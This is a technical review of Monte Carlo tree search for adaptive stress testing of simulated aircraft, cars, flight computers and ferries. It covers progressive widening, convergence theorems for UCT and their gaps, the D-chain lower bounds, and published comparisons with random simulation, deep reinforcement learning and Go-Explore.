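- The player also has to find out which of the K arms is best. If β is above 1, most arms are clearly worse than the best, and each costs a roughly constant number of trials, apart from a logarithmic factor. This loses about K.

Setting the two equal gives K = n^(β/(1+β)). If β is below 1, so many arms are close to the best that telling them apart becomes the main source of regret, and the same calculation gives K = n^(β/2).

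The exponent β/(1+β) acts as α in progressive widening. The ACAS X value of 0.85 corresponds to β ≈ 5.7, and α = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. Halving the tolerated shortfall makes a good enough seed twice as hard to find when β = 1 and about 50 times as hard when β = 5.7. An α of 0.85 is therefore suitable if excellent seeds are extremely rare but somewhat worse ones are increasingly common.

Progress is then slow even with many draws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 320 seeds would typically fall short of the best possible seed by 0.36, and the best of 2,000 by 0.26.

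Failures that come without warning don't fit this description. If one seed in 10,000 leads to a collision and all the others are equally harmless, there are no intermediate seeds, and no value of β applies. The search needs to try about 10,000 seeds, however it divides its runs among them.

The calculation also concerns cumulative regret, although simple regret is closer to a tester's goal. Carpentier and Valko describe a similar conflict for simple regret in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*. A larger sample of arms is more likely to contain a good one, but it makes the best arm in the sample harder to identify accurately.

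In a tree, the best α also depends on the node's depth. Repeating a seed for the last second of an encounter gives no new information, so the program should draw a new seed on every visit there, but seeds for the first second need repeated runs. MCTS-SA uses the same k and α at both depths.

### Where new disturbances come from

The number of seeds the search needs depends on how it chooses them. MCTS-SA draws each new seed at random, so extreme manoeuvres come up as rarely as the disturbance model predicts. If the simulator lets the tester set the disturbance directly, the search can draw from a broader distribution. Suppose the rare first manoeuvre covers 1% of the possible commands, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. If half of the new children came from the model and half were spread evenly over all possible commands, 320 draws would include the manoeuvre with a probability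 of 80%, compared with 3% if all of them came from the model.

This doesn't change which failure counts as most likely, because the reward still uses the likelihood from the original model, however the program chose the disturbance. But rollouts should still draw mostly from the model. If every second of a run contained an extreme command, any failures would be too improbable to be useful.

If the simulator accepts only seeds, the program can still screen them by the likelihood that the simulator returns for each disturbance. Trying 50 seeds for the first second takes 50 simulator steps, as many as one full run. The program could then keep one of the unusual seeds as the new child. Screening takes more steps deeper in the tree, because the simulator has to replay the earlier seconds for every candidate.

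Random seeds can also waste runs if there are few possible disturbances. With continuous disturbances, every seed gives a different one, as Lee and colleagues note. Elhagrasy and colleagues instead tested chips using grids of 24, 288 and 875 combinations of stress settings. With each grid, the root had 30 seeds after 500 runs. Thirty random draws from 24 combinations include about 17 different ones, so on the smallest grid about 13 seeds were probably duplicates, and the search divided its runs among identical branches.

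MCTS-SA adds one node per run, so 500 runs produce a tree of about 500 nodes with any grid. Elhagrasy and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that the tree was no larger with the finest grid. That grid has 875 combinations, so the 30 seeds covered only about 3% of the first moves. The success rate still rose from 0% with the coarsest grid to 29% with the finest. They attribute this to finer control, which allowed a narrow path between too little wear and too much.

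#### Hill climbing

In the second version of their search, Zhang and colleagues use hill climbing to choose the children that widening adds. When a node is below its cap, the program selects a connected block of input regions it hasn't tried there and searches the block for the input that brings the car closest to violating the requirement. The region that contains this input becomes the new child. The basic version picks an untried region at random and does the hill climbing afterwards.

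Zhang and colleagues set k = 0.7 and α = 0.85. With these values, the root has all 15 regions after 34 passes, compared with 15 passes in the basic version. The extra passes let the search return to good regions before it has tried them all.

Only the searches with the optimiser CMA-ES used the same settings for both versions. In those searches, the version with widening found violations in 75 of 80 and the basic version in 73. Across all three optimisers, the difference was clearest on requirement S5, which concerns sudden drops in engine speed. The version with widening succeeded in 30 of 30 searches on S5, and the basic version in 23. Because the version with widening both added regions more slowly and chose them better, these results don't show how much each change helped.

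#### Learning from earlier disturbances

Hill climbing uses several simulator runs for each new child. Other methods reuse the results of disturbances already in the tree. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to the returns so far and proposes a disturbance whose predicted return is good or very uncertain. This suits slow simulators, because fitting the model then takes little time compared with a run.

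Voronoi widening is simpler. The program sometimes draws a new disturbance at random, and otherwise draws one closer to the best disturbance so far than to any other it has tried. If a moderate left turn nearly caused a collision, the program would soon try slightly tighter and slightly wider turns.

Optimistic optimisation divides the range of disturbances into smaller and smaller regions and gives each region its own bonus. Quinteiro, Melo and Santos, in *Limited depth bandit-based strategy for Monte Carlo planning in continuous action spaces*, limit how finely the method divides the range, which makes it faster and saves memory. Their version has the same cumulative regret as the original in the long run, and they use it to choose actions in a tree search.

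All three methods assume that similar disturbances have similar results. They can't work with bare seeds, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. They can also keep the search close to the first near miss it finds, so it's safer to draw some of the new children from the disturbance model.

A program can also use results from other parts of the tree to decide which option to add. Totis, Pozanco and Borrajo (2025), in *Unveiling Interesting Insights*, use tree search to look for notable patterns in tables of data. Their program records how much each choice, such as a particular column, has improved results anywhere in the tree, and favours successful choices when it adds an option. A stress-testing program could similarly favour left turns in the fifth second because they helped in the third.

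In one experiment, Totis and colleagues ranked ten versions of the program from fastest to slowest at finding a single planted pattern. The version that favoured successful choices had an average rank of 2.9, while an otherwise identical version that added options at random averaged 3.8. Ranks varied by about two places from one dataset to the next, so the benefit is uncertain.

Coulom's ranking of Go moves goes further, because the program learned it before the search began. A tester could train a neural network on earlier encounters to propose dangerous disturbances, but would have far fewer examples than Coulom, who had about 132,000 moves by strong players. The search for failures of ACAS X that TCAS would avoid took 8.1 million runs, and the 27,000 runs that Lee and colleagues kept included only 28 failures. The network would therefore have to learn mainly from near misses, which may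 not resemble the failures that matter most.

### Tests of k and α

There is little evidence on which values of k and α work best. Lee and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Elhagrasy and colleagues each used only one pair of values. Only Totis and colleagues compared several exponents, and their program analyses data rather than testing safety.

The table shows how many disturbances each rule allows after 2,000 visits to the root. The last column gives the probability that this many random draws include a disturbance that occurs, on average, once in 10,000 draws.

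| Rule | Options at the root | Average visits per option | Chance of including the rare disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totis and colleagues, k = 1, α = 0.25 | 7 | 290 | 0.07% |
| Coulom, for Go | 10 | 200 | Doesn't apply, since moves are ranked |
| Totis and colleagues, k = 1, α = 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 0.4% |
| Elhagrasy and colleagues, k = 3, α = 0.5 | 134 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Totis and colleagues, k = 1, α = 0.75 | 299 | 7 | 2.9% |
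| Lee and colleagues, k = 0.5, α = 0.85 | 320 | 6 | 3.1% |
| New option on every visit | 2,000 | 1 | 18% |

The numbers are calculated from the formulas, and a program may produce different ones. Elhagrasy and colleagues report 30 seeds at the root after 500 runs and 70 after 5,000. Their formula allows 67 and 212, and they don't explain the difference.

The experiment with a single planted pattern most resembles a search for one rare failure. Totis and colleagues hid the pattern in ten datasets and gave each version of the program up to 500 runs to find it. An exponent of 0.5 had an average rank of 4.1 (lower is better), compared with 4.9 for 0.75 and 5.9 for 0.25. Given how much the ranks varied, these differences could be chance. Versions with a fixed number of options per node did clearly worse, with average ranks of 7.3 for six options and 8.5 for three. The first options were chosen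 at random, and these versions couldn't add better ones later.

In a second experiment, where the goal was to find as many patterns as possible, an exponent of 0.25 was the most reliable of the three, and the fixed numbers did well. Many of the patterns were variations of one another, so a search could score highly by staying near its first success. A tester who counts failing runs without checking whether they are variants of the same failure could widen too slowly as a result.

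## What is proved about finding the failure, and how slow can the search be?

Under several theorems, UCT or a variant of it converges on the best sequence of choices if it runs long enough. None of these theorems covers stress testing as Lee and colleagues practise it, and on some problems convergence takes far longer than trying every possible sequence.

### The 2006 theorem and its gap

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem covers problems with D steps, a finite number of actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, when UCT uses the UCB1 bonus multiplied by D. After n runs, the estimated value of the starting position should have an error of order log n / n, and the probability of choosing the wrong first action should fall to zero as a power of n. Kocsis and Szepesvári left out most of the proofs for lack of space.

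Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in the full version of the proof. The proof starts at the last decision, where UCB1 is applied to an ordinary bandit problem, and works upwards. One level higher, each reward is the outcome of another bandit search, and the proof requires the averages of these rewards to settle quickly, with large deviations exponentially unlikely. This step relies on a lemma that assumes a kind of independence between successive runs. That assumption fails because the search chooses each run based on earlier results.

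The gap may be impossible to close in this form. Even with fixed arms, UCB sometimes neglects the best arm for a very long time. Audibert and colleagues showed that the probability of this falls only as a power of the number of trials. According to Shah and colleagues, Salomon and Audibert later proved that no strategy can improve on this rate unless it knows the number of trials in advance.

The theorem is therefore unproved, though nobody has refuted its claim that UCT converges eventually. The logarithm in the bonus keeps growing, so UCT keeps returning to every branch. Dam and colleagues adapted the 2006 theorems one by one to the power-mean backup, so their convergence results have the same gap.

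### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the proof by changing the algorithm. They replaced the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the number of visits:

bonus = constant × N^(1/4) / √N(a)

If an action has six visits at a node with 2,000, its UCB1 bonus is 1.6 and its new bonus, with a constant of 1, is 2.7. If the node has a million visits, the bonuses are 2.1 and 12.9. The new rule therefore returns to rarely tried actions much sooner.

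With this bonus, the error of the estimated value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, apart from a remainder that depends on how well the program evaluates the states at the bottom of the tree. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, finitely many actions, bounded rewards, and actions that always lead to the same next state. Seeds satisfy the last condition, and there are finitely many of them, but far too many for a node to try each one.

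The constant in the bonus also depends on the tree's depth. The proof requires very strong concentration at the bottom because each level above weakens it. If results at the bottom are as noisy as coin tosses, the formulas require a constant of about 5 × 10¹⁴ at the lowest level of a 50-step tree. The search would then be indistinguishable from even sampling for any realistic number of runs.

Later work has extended the repaired theorem but kept the larger bonus. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) allows random transitions if the number of steps is fixed. To calculate the exploration constants, the user must also estimate the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. A tester rarely knows this gap, and it may be close to zero if many slightly different manoeuvres lead to the same collision. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte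 Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses a polynomial bonus, but replaces the mean with the entropic risk measure, a nonlinear average that gives extreme results more weight.

An older algorithm, adaptive multi-stage sampling, avoids the problem of dependent runs by searching recursively, so that each node faces an ordinary bandit problem. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) gives its error as of order H ln N / N, where H is the number of steps and N is the number of samples at each state. Its running time is of order (|A|·N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues' driving tests have 15 input regions and five stages, so even one sample per region at every state (N = 15) would take on the order of 225⁵, or about 6 × 10¹¹, operations.

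### Widening with a guarantee

None of these results covers progressive widening. The paper by Couëtoux and colleagues that introduced double progressive widening doesn't contain a convergence proof. Its preprint gives an informal argument, and the conclusion lists a formal proof of consistency as the main further work.

*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) supplied a proof two years later. The proof allows infinitely many actions and random transitions. It assumes that the final reward lies between 0 and 1, and that a newly drawn action has a probability of at least θ·Δ^p of coming within Δ of the best possible value, for some θ above 0 and p above 1. This condition is weak, since a failure that comes without warning after one seed in 10,000 satisfies it with θ = 1/10,000.

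The guarantee is weak as well. After n runs, the most-visited action at the root is within an amount of order n^(−1/(10D)) of the best. For D = 50, halving this error takes 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many runs. The theorem also prescribes the widening exponent at every depth, and at the root it is

α = 1/(10D − 3).

For D = 50, α is about 0.002, compared with 0.85 in the ACAS X tests. At that value, the search would add its second seed at the root only after 2⁴⁹⁷ runs, or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁹. In their own experiments, Auger and colleagues fixed α and the exploration exponent at values they had quickly tuned by hand. They also say they don't know whether similar results hold with the usual logarithmic bonus.

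The table compares the conditions with the ACAS X tests.

| Result | Bonus | Rewards | Options at a node | Error after n runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocsis and Szepesvári (proof incomplete) | Logarithmic, times D | 0 to 1 per step | Finite | log n / n |
| Shah and colleagues | N^(1/4) / √N(a), times a constant | Bounded | Finite | 1/√n |
| Auger and colleagues | Power of N | 0 to 1 at the end | Infinite, with very slow widening | n^(−1/(10D)) |
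| ACAS X tests | Logarithmic, c = 100 | No fixed limit | 4.3 billion seeds, with fast widening | No theorem |

Unbounded rewards are the easiest mismatch to remove. If a pilot's climb rate follows a normal distribution, for example, its log-likelihood has no lower limit. A tester could set a very low minimum for each step's log-likelihood, which would affect only runs too improbable to matter. But c = 100 would still be too small for the 2006 theorem. If a single step's reward can vary by 5,000 feet, the theorem, read literally, requires c = √2 × 50 × 5,000, or about 354,000.

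### A weaker guarantee for MCTS-SA

MCTS-SA has a simple guarantee that requires none of these conditions. Whenever progressive widening adds a new seed at the root, the rest of that run is a rollout, so every seed in the run is random and the run is an ordinary random simulation. After N runs, the search has therefore made about k·N^α random simulations, whatever the rewards and the exploration constant.

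With the settings of Lee and colleagues, tree search needs at most about 65,000 runs on average to find a failure with a probability of one in 5,700, or 11 times as many as random simulation. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, the limit is about 95 billion runs, or 95 times as many. These limits cover the worst case, in which nothing the search learns from miss distances is useful.

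### A chain of tempting exits

Without this supply of random runs, misleading rewards can delay UCT almost without limit. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a problem now called the D-chain. At each of D levels, the player either continues or leaves. Leaving at level d earns 1 − d/D, so the reward for leaving falls steadily from almost 1 at the first level to 0 at the last. Continuing at all D levels earns 1, the highest reward.

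In stress testing, the end of the chain is the failure and the exits are near misses. Suppose two aircraft collide only if one of them keeps turning away from the other for ten steps, until it has come full circle. If it doesn't turn at all, they miss each other by 500 feet. If it stops after one step, they miss by 1,000 feet, and so on up to 5,000 feet if it stops after nine. Each of the first nine steps towards the collision widens the miss, so the search gets better results by stopping the turn earlier, which leads it away from the failure.

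The delay follows from comparing scores at each level. Let m_d be the number of runs that have gone on at least d times, and m′_d the number that left at level d, so that m_(d−1) = m_d + m′_d and m₀ is the total number of runs. Coquelin and Munos first consider the bonus m_(d−1)^(1/4) / √m, where m is the number of visits to the option. This is Shah and colleagues' bonus with a constant of 1.

1. Leaving at level d always earns 1 − d/D.
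2. Until the search first reaches the end, runs that go on at level d earn at most 1 − (d+1)/D, because the best exit still ahead of them is the next one.
3. Going on is therefore at least 1/D behind in average reward. The search chooses it only if its bonus makes up the difference:

m_(d−1)^(1/4) / √m_d ≥ 1/D + m_(d−1)^(1/4) / √m′_d.

4. Leaving out the 1/D shows that m′_d is at least as large as m_d. The number of visits therefore at least doubles with each level towards the root: m_(d−1) ≥ 2·m_d.
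5. Leaving out the last term instead gives m_(d−1) ≥ m_d² / D⁴.

On the run that first reaches the end, the inequality must hold at every level except the last, where the search has not yet tried continuing. The search has visited that last decision once before. Counting back from there toward the root, the number of visits therefore doubles at each level until it exceeds 2D⁴, and then roughly squares at each level, so the total grows double exponentially with depth.

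UCT's logarithmic bonus makes the delay longer. The fifth step becomes m_(d−1) ≥ e^(m_d / 2D²), so the lower bound at each level is exponential, rather than quadratic, in the number at the level below.

The next table gives the minimum number of runs before the search first reaches the end. The numbers come from solving the inequality in step 3 level by level, keeping both terms, and from doing the same for UCT with c = √2. The second column gives the number of paths in a full tree with two choices at each level, which is the number of runs needed to try every path.

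| Levels | All paths | Bonus with N^(1/4) | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 74 | 70 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,400 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18,000 | more than 10⁷⁹ |
| 20 | 1 million | about 10⁷⁰ | far larger still |
| 25 | 34 million | more than 10⁸⁸⁰ | far larger still |

Short chains slow UCT only a little, but with ten levels it already needs more runs than any computer could carry out. The repaired bonus delays this problem but doesn't remove it. This is consistent with the 1/√n guarantee of Shah and colleagues, because its constant can grow enormously with depth.

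### Errors in the published numbers

Coquelin and Munos calculate that the search needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ runs to find the failure in a chain of 20 levels. They start with two visits near the end of the chain and apply only the squaring step. Each squaring also squares the earlier divisions by D⁴, where D is the number of levels, so the exponents should add up as 1 + 2 + 4 + …. Coquelin and Munos instead add 1 + 2 + 3 + …. The correct sum puts the bound below one run, so it doesn't show that the search is slow.

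Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof by using the doubling step until the count is large enough for squaring to increase it. For the N^(1/4) bonus, their formula gives a minimum of

2^(2^j), where j is D − 2 − 4·log₂ D, rounded down.

They also covered the rule used in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, where the bonus is proportional to √N / (N(a) + 1). But the numerical examples in their paper don't follow from the formulas either.

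| Bonus | Levels | Minimum printed | Minimum according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(1/4) | 25 | 2^1,024 | 2¹⁶ |
| AlphaGo, with a constant of 2 | 20 | 2^2,048 | 2²⁵⁶ |
| UCT | 16 | e^(e²⁵) | e³² |

For 25 levels, the formula gives only 65,536 runs, fewer than the 34 million needed to try every path. This is lower than necessary, since applying the doubling and squaring steps directly, and taking the larger result at each level, gives about 2.8 trillion runs (roughly 2⁴¹). The full inequality gives more than 10⁸⁸⁰, so the printed minimum of 2^1,024 is true even though the proof doesn't establish it. The same is true of the printed minimum for UCT.

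Orseau and Munos's conclusion also holds, because their formula grows extremely fast as the chain gets longer. For 40 levels, it gives at least 2^65,536 runs, while exhaustive search takes 2^40, or about a trillion.

### Ways out of the chain

Orseau and Munos point out that the bound doesn't apply to a program that never visits the same final state twice. If every exit ends the run, such a program reaches the end of the chain after at most D + 1 runs.

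This helps much less in an aircraft encounter. An aircraft that stops turning after the first second still has 49 seconds to fly, and each second has billions of possible seeds. The program could close that branch only after trying every continuation, even if they all lead to the same miss distance.

The random runs of MCTS-SA are more useful here. Suppose half of all seeds continue the chain at each level. A random run then has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the end of a ten-level chain. With the ACAS X settings for widening, the search reaches the end within about 8,600 runs on average, while UCT with two fixed options needs more than 10⁷⁹. For 25 levels, the upper limit on that average is about 1.8 billion runs, roughly 50 times as many as plain random simulation needs, because the search spends most of its runs on the exits.

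A tester who turns widening off to save runs, or limits the search to a small fixed set of manoeuvres, loses this protection. Reserving a fixed share of runs for random simulation would restore it. If one run in ten is random, the search takes at most ten times as long on average as random simulation alone.

### Safer rules and what they cost

The average result under a node can stay far below the best one for a long time, and the usual exploration bonus is too small to make up the difference. Coquelin and Munos propose three rules whose scores are, with high probability, upper bounds on the best value under a node.

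#### A bonus that grows with the remaining depth

Nodes near the root need a larger bonus because there are more decisions below them that the search may still get wrong. Coquelin and Munos's rule multiplies the main part of the bonus by roughly 2.4 for every remaining level. With high probability, and for any arrangement of rewards, cumulative regret is then at most on the order of 2.4^D · √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

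For D = 25, the multiplier at the first decision is about 2.6 billion. The regret bound exceeds the number of runs, and so is meaningless, until the search has made about 10²² runs. Coquelin and Munos tightened the constants in the conference version of the paper, posted online in 2014, but this reduces the figure only about fourfold. The rule also wastes runs on easy problems. If one half of the tree contains only zeros and the other only ones, UCT quickly favors the half with ones, while the safer rule divides its runs almost evenly between the halves for a time that grows exponentially with depth.

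The slowdown is tolerable in shallow trees. With five levels, the multiplier at the first decision is about 57, so this rule would suit a search that divides an encounter into a few long stages better than one that makes a decision every second.

#### UCB on complete paths

Flat UCB treats every complete path as an arm of one large bandit problem. Each node takes the highest upper confidence bound among its children, so the search always follows the path with the highest bound. It doesn't average good and bad paths together, so the D-chain loses its effect. With high probability, total regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of runs.

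But that limit is proportional to the number of paths, which is 2^D with two actions per step, because the search initially has no reason to prefer any path. Flat UCB avoids being misled by averages, but it loses most of the benefit of using a tree.

#### Limits on how much a branch can vary

The third rule, Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), assumes that the user knows a limit δ_d on how much results can differ below a node at depth d. A node's score is either the highest score among its children or the sum of its own average, δ_d and a confidence interval, whichever is smaller. When δ_d is small, the search can abandon a branch with a poor average without trying every path in it. With δ_d = 0 the rule is essentially UCT, and with an infinite δ_d it is flat UCB.

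Coquelin and Munos tested BAST on finding the maximum of a wavy function from noisy yes-or-no measurements. The function's slope was always below 7. With δ = 7, BAST had lower regret than flat UCB after a million measurements, and it still did with δ = 20, a poor estimate.

In stress testing, physics could supply the limits. Suppose that the miss distances of two continuations of an encounter can differ by at most 100 feet for each second that remains. With ten seconds left, a branch whose runs all miss by 3,000 feet can't contain a collision, so the search can close it. With 40 seconds left, the limit is 4,000 feet, so the search can't rule out a collision in that branch. The reward also jumps when a near miss becomes a failure, and δ_d must include that jump.

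BAST wouldn't help with the D-chain, where the reward of 1 and the worthless last exit stay in the same branch until the final decision, so a valid δ_d must stay at 1 until then. In the conference version, Coquelin and Munos showed that the assumption needs to hold only along one path to the best result, but the D-chain violates it along that path.

### When nothing guides the search

Suppose a simulator allows M different paths, exactly one of them ends in a failure, and the tester has no reason to suspect one more than another. All harmless runs look the same. A harmless run then rules out one path and reveals nothing about the others, so no method can do better than try the paths in some order without repeating any. The failure is equally likely to be first, last or anywhere in between, and the average number of runs is

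(1 + 2 + … + M) / M = (M + 1)/2.

Random simulation, which can repeat paths, takes M runs on average, so the best possible method saves only half of them. A neural network, a different exploration constant or a better backup rule can't improve on this, because the search has nothing to learn from until it finds the first failure.

With two possible manoeuvres in each of 50 seconds, M is 2⁵⁰, and the search takes about 560 trillion runs on average. If the tester could see after each harmless run in which second the first wrong manoeuvre occurred, they could correct that manoeuvre and try again, and would find the failure in at most 51 runs.

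## When does tree search beat random sampling and other methods?

Most simulators report a miss distance, which gives the search some guidance but doesn't identify every wrong manoeuvre. Much of what tree search gains in practice depends on how well this distance guides the search. Few published tests include random simulation as a baseline, and none of the tests below measures the contributions of the UCB bonus, progressive widening and the miss distance separately.

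### Flight plans: random simulation and the cross-entropy method

Tree search had its largest reported lead over random simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. The system under test was the part of a flight computer that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path. On a route from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the search chose 12 waypoints and the wind at each. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

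The predictor needs a complete flight plan, so the researchers ran it once at the end of each run, and all earlier rewards were zero. The final reward was

log p − d for a harmless run, and 100 × (log p − d) after a failure,

where p is the likelihood of the plan and d = 100 × ln(10 feet / largest error). Since d is negative after a failure, worse failures earn more, unlike in the usual AST reward.

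Tree search was compared with plain random simulation and two other methods. One sampled routes from a database of real flight procedures. The other, the cross-entropy method, fits a probability distribution to the best runs of a batch, draws the next batch from it, and repeats. The cross-entropy method started with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50, because close waypoints cause problems. Each method had 5,000 runs.

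| Method | Runs with a failure | First failure at run | Likelihood of failures, relative to random simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | – | – |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | 13.1 |

(The printed definition of the last column is a ratio of logarithms, but the values only make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves.)

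The count of 4,394 failures mostly reflects how often the search repeated a failure it had already found. Many of the failures came from two nearly identical waypoints in a row. One such pair is enough to cause a failure, so once the search has a seed that produces it, most runs with that seed probably fail. The exploration constant was 10, so the bonus at the root never exceeded about 29 points. A turn that overshoots by 3 nautical miles, as in the published example, scores about 65,000 points if the plan's log-likelihood is −100, while a typical harmless run scores about −500. After such a failure, the bonus was too small to do almost anything to steer the search elsewhere.

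The number of runs before the first failure is a better measure of discovery. At a rate of 5 failures in 5,000 runs, random simulation has a 6% chance of finding one within 61 runs, so with only one search per method, tree search may have been faster or just lucky. Each tree search rollout also reused the best seed so far for its middle waypoint, a shortcut that random simulation lacked. The researchers credit this shortcut with finding failures faster, but they didn't test the search without it. They left out their sensitivity analysis of c, k and α for brevity.

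The reward could also hide mild failures. With the same log-likelihood of −100, an error of 12 feet is a failure, but it scores about −8,200, far below a harmless run. Multiplying by 100 helps only when the severity outweighs how unlikely the plan is.

The cross-entropy method did poorly even though the researchers had directed it towards close waypoints. Moss (2021) warns in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* that the method can get stuck in local minima and needs enough runs to fit its distribution accurately. A single bell-shaped distribution also describes rare waypoint pairs badly, because it can make one close pair common only by moving all 12 waypoints closer together. That would explain the tiny likelihoods.

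### A pedestrian at a crosswalk: deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose disturbances and adjusts it after each batch of runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with tree search on a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. Both methods controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. A collision ended the run. The penalty for a run without a collision was 10,000 points plus 1,000 per metre between car and pedestrian. Each step also carried a penalty, which was larger for less likely disturbances.

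Koren and colleagues concluded that deep reinforcement learning found more probable collisions than tree search did, with less than 1% of the simulator steps. But they multiplied the average number of steps tree search needed to find a collision by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result, and didn't do the same for deep reinforcement learning. The next table gives the number of steps for a single search.

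| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep RL | Reward, tree search | Same path without sensor errors | Reward, deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Tree search needed 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning in the first and third scenarios. In the second, where the pedestrian only had to keep walking to be hit, deep reinforcement learning needed 43 times as many steps as tree search. Even with the factor of 100, deep reinforcement learning used 43% as many steps as tree search in that scenario, not less than 1%. The counts also measure different things, because those for tree search end at the first collision, while those for deep reinforcement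 learning cover the training that produced the reported path.

The difference in likelihood is more convincing, and random seeds explain much of it. A seed sets six numbers per pedestrian, each drawn from a bell curve around zero. If the seeds draw from the same model that the reward uses, an average draw lowers the reward by about 1.2 points, or 120 over 100 steps. The path that tree search found in the first scenario lowered it by 131, so its disturbances were no more likely than those of an ordinary random run. Only one seed in 70 brings all six numbers close to zero (within a total distance of one standard deviation). With two pedestrians, a seed sets twelve numbers, and only one in 71,000 brings them all that close. A neural network can learn to keep the sensor errors at zero and change only the pedestrian's path.

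Setting the sensor errors to zero closes 87% of the gap in the first scenario, though Koren and colleagues only recalculated the reward and didn't check that the collision still happened. The network, unlike tree search, also received the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a tree search with direct control of the disturbances would have performed. It also has no random baseline, and in the second scenario random simulation would probably have found collisions too.

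### Searching without a miss distance

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) reused the crosswalk scenario but removed the distance from the reward. They added a third method, Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) had developed for video games where points are very rare. Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has reached. For each run, it picks one, returns to exactly that situation, and explores from there.

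In the crosswalk version, the program groups situations by time step and latest action, rounded to a coarse grid. It favors starting runs from situations it has rarely chosen or seen and from those with a high estimated value, which depends on the best continuation rather than the average. After the starting point, it chooses actions at random. A run can start near the end of the encounter as easily as at the beginning, whereas a tree with progressive widening covers only the early steps well.

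All three methods had 100 training iterations with the same batch size.

| Scenario | Distance in reward | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Tree search | Deep RL | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | Found | Found, likeliest | Found |
| Medium | No | 6 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | Found, likeliest | None | Found |
| Hard | No | 6 m away | 100 of 0.05 s | None | None | Found |

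Koren and Kochenderfer changed both the starting position and the reward between the easy and medium scenarios. The pedestrian who starts 4 metres away is hit when behaving normally, while the one who starts 6 metres away has to do something unlikely to be hit. Deep reinforcement learning may therefore have failed because the reward didn't include the distance, because collisions were rarer, or both. A run from 6 metres with the distance included in the reward would have shown whether its absence mattered.

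Without the distance term, every harmless run receives the same large penalty, so the scores of harmless runs differ only by how likely their disturbances are. This steers the search towards normal walking, which doesn't cause a collision in the medium scenario. Tree search still found a collision, probably because of its random rollouts, so plain random simulation might have done equally well, but Koren and Kochenderfer didn't include it in their comparison.

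The step from medium to hard changes less, but besides lengthening the search, it makes collisions rarer under every method that relies on random actions. Both encounters last five seconds, but the hard one has twice as many independent random accelerations, each half as long. More of them cancel out, so the typical random change in the pedestrian's speed shrinks by 29% and random pedestrians stray less. Go-Explore overcame this, possibly because it could save a useful swerve and continue from it. It replaced the bonus, the backup and the choice of starting points together, so we can't tell which change helped.

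Koren and Kochenderfer also combined methods by training a neural network with the backward algorithm after each search that found a collision. Training starts at the last step of the known failure, where a collision is easy to produce, and gradually moves the starting point back. This made every failure more likely, and in the easy scenario tree search followed by training came very close to the best possible reward. Training used batches ten times as large as the search did, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement.

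### Ferries and slow simulators

A realistic simulator can take a second or more per run, which makes long searches expensive. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried three remedies on tests of an autonomous passenger ferry in Norway:

- **Pruning** commits to the most-visited first move after 500 runs, discards the others, and continues from there.
- **Neural networks** learn from earlier searches. One suggests moves for rollouts, and the other adds its own estimate of a move's value to the UCT formula.
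- **Memoisation** saves the simulator's state at the new starting point, so later runs don't have to repeat the steps before it.

They tested the networks on a simple simulator in which one vessel steers towards another that sails straight ahead without reacting to its surroundings. Each version made 200 searches of 9,000 runs each.

| Version | Searches that found a collision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search (MCTS-SA) | 71 |
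| Pruning only | 59 |
| Pruning and value network | 41 |
| Pruning and rollout network | 74 |
| Pruning and both networks | 78 |

This is the most careful ablation among these studies, though it doesn't vary c or the widening rule. Pruning alone probably hurts, because the search can discard the right first move after only 500 runs. The value network alone made the search much worse than ordinary tree search, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A network trained on searches that found no collisions may reinforce their mistakes. The lead of 78 over 71 could easily be due to chance.

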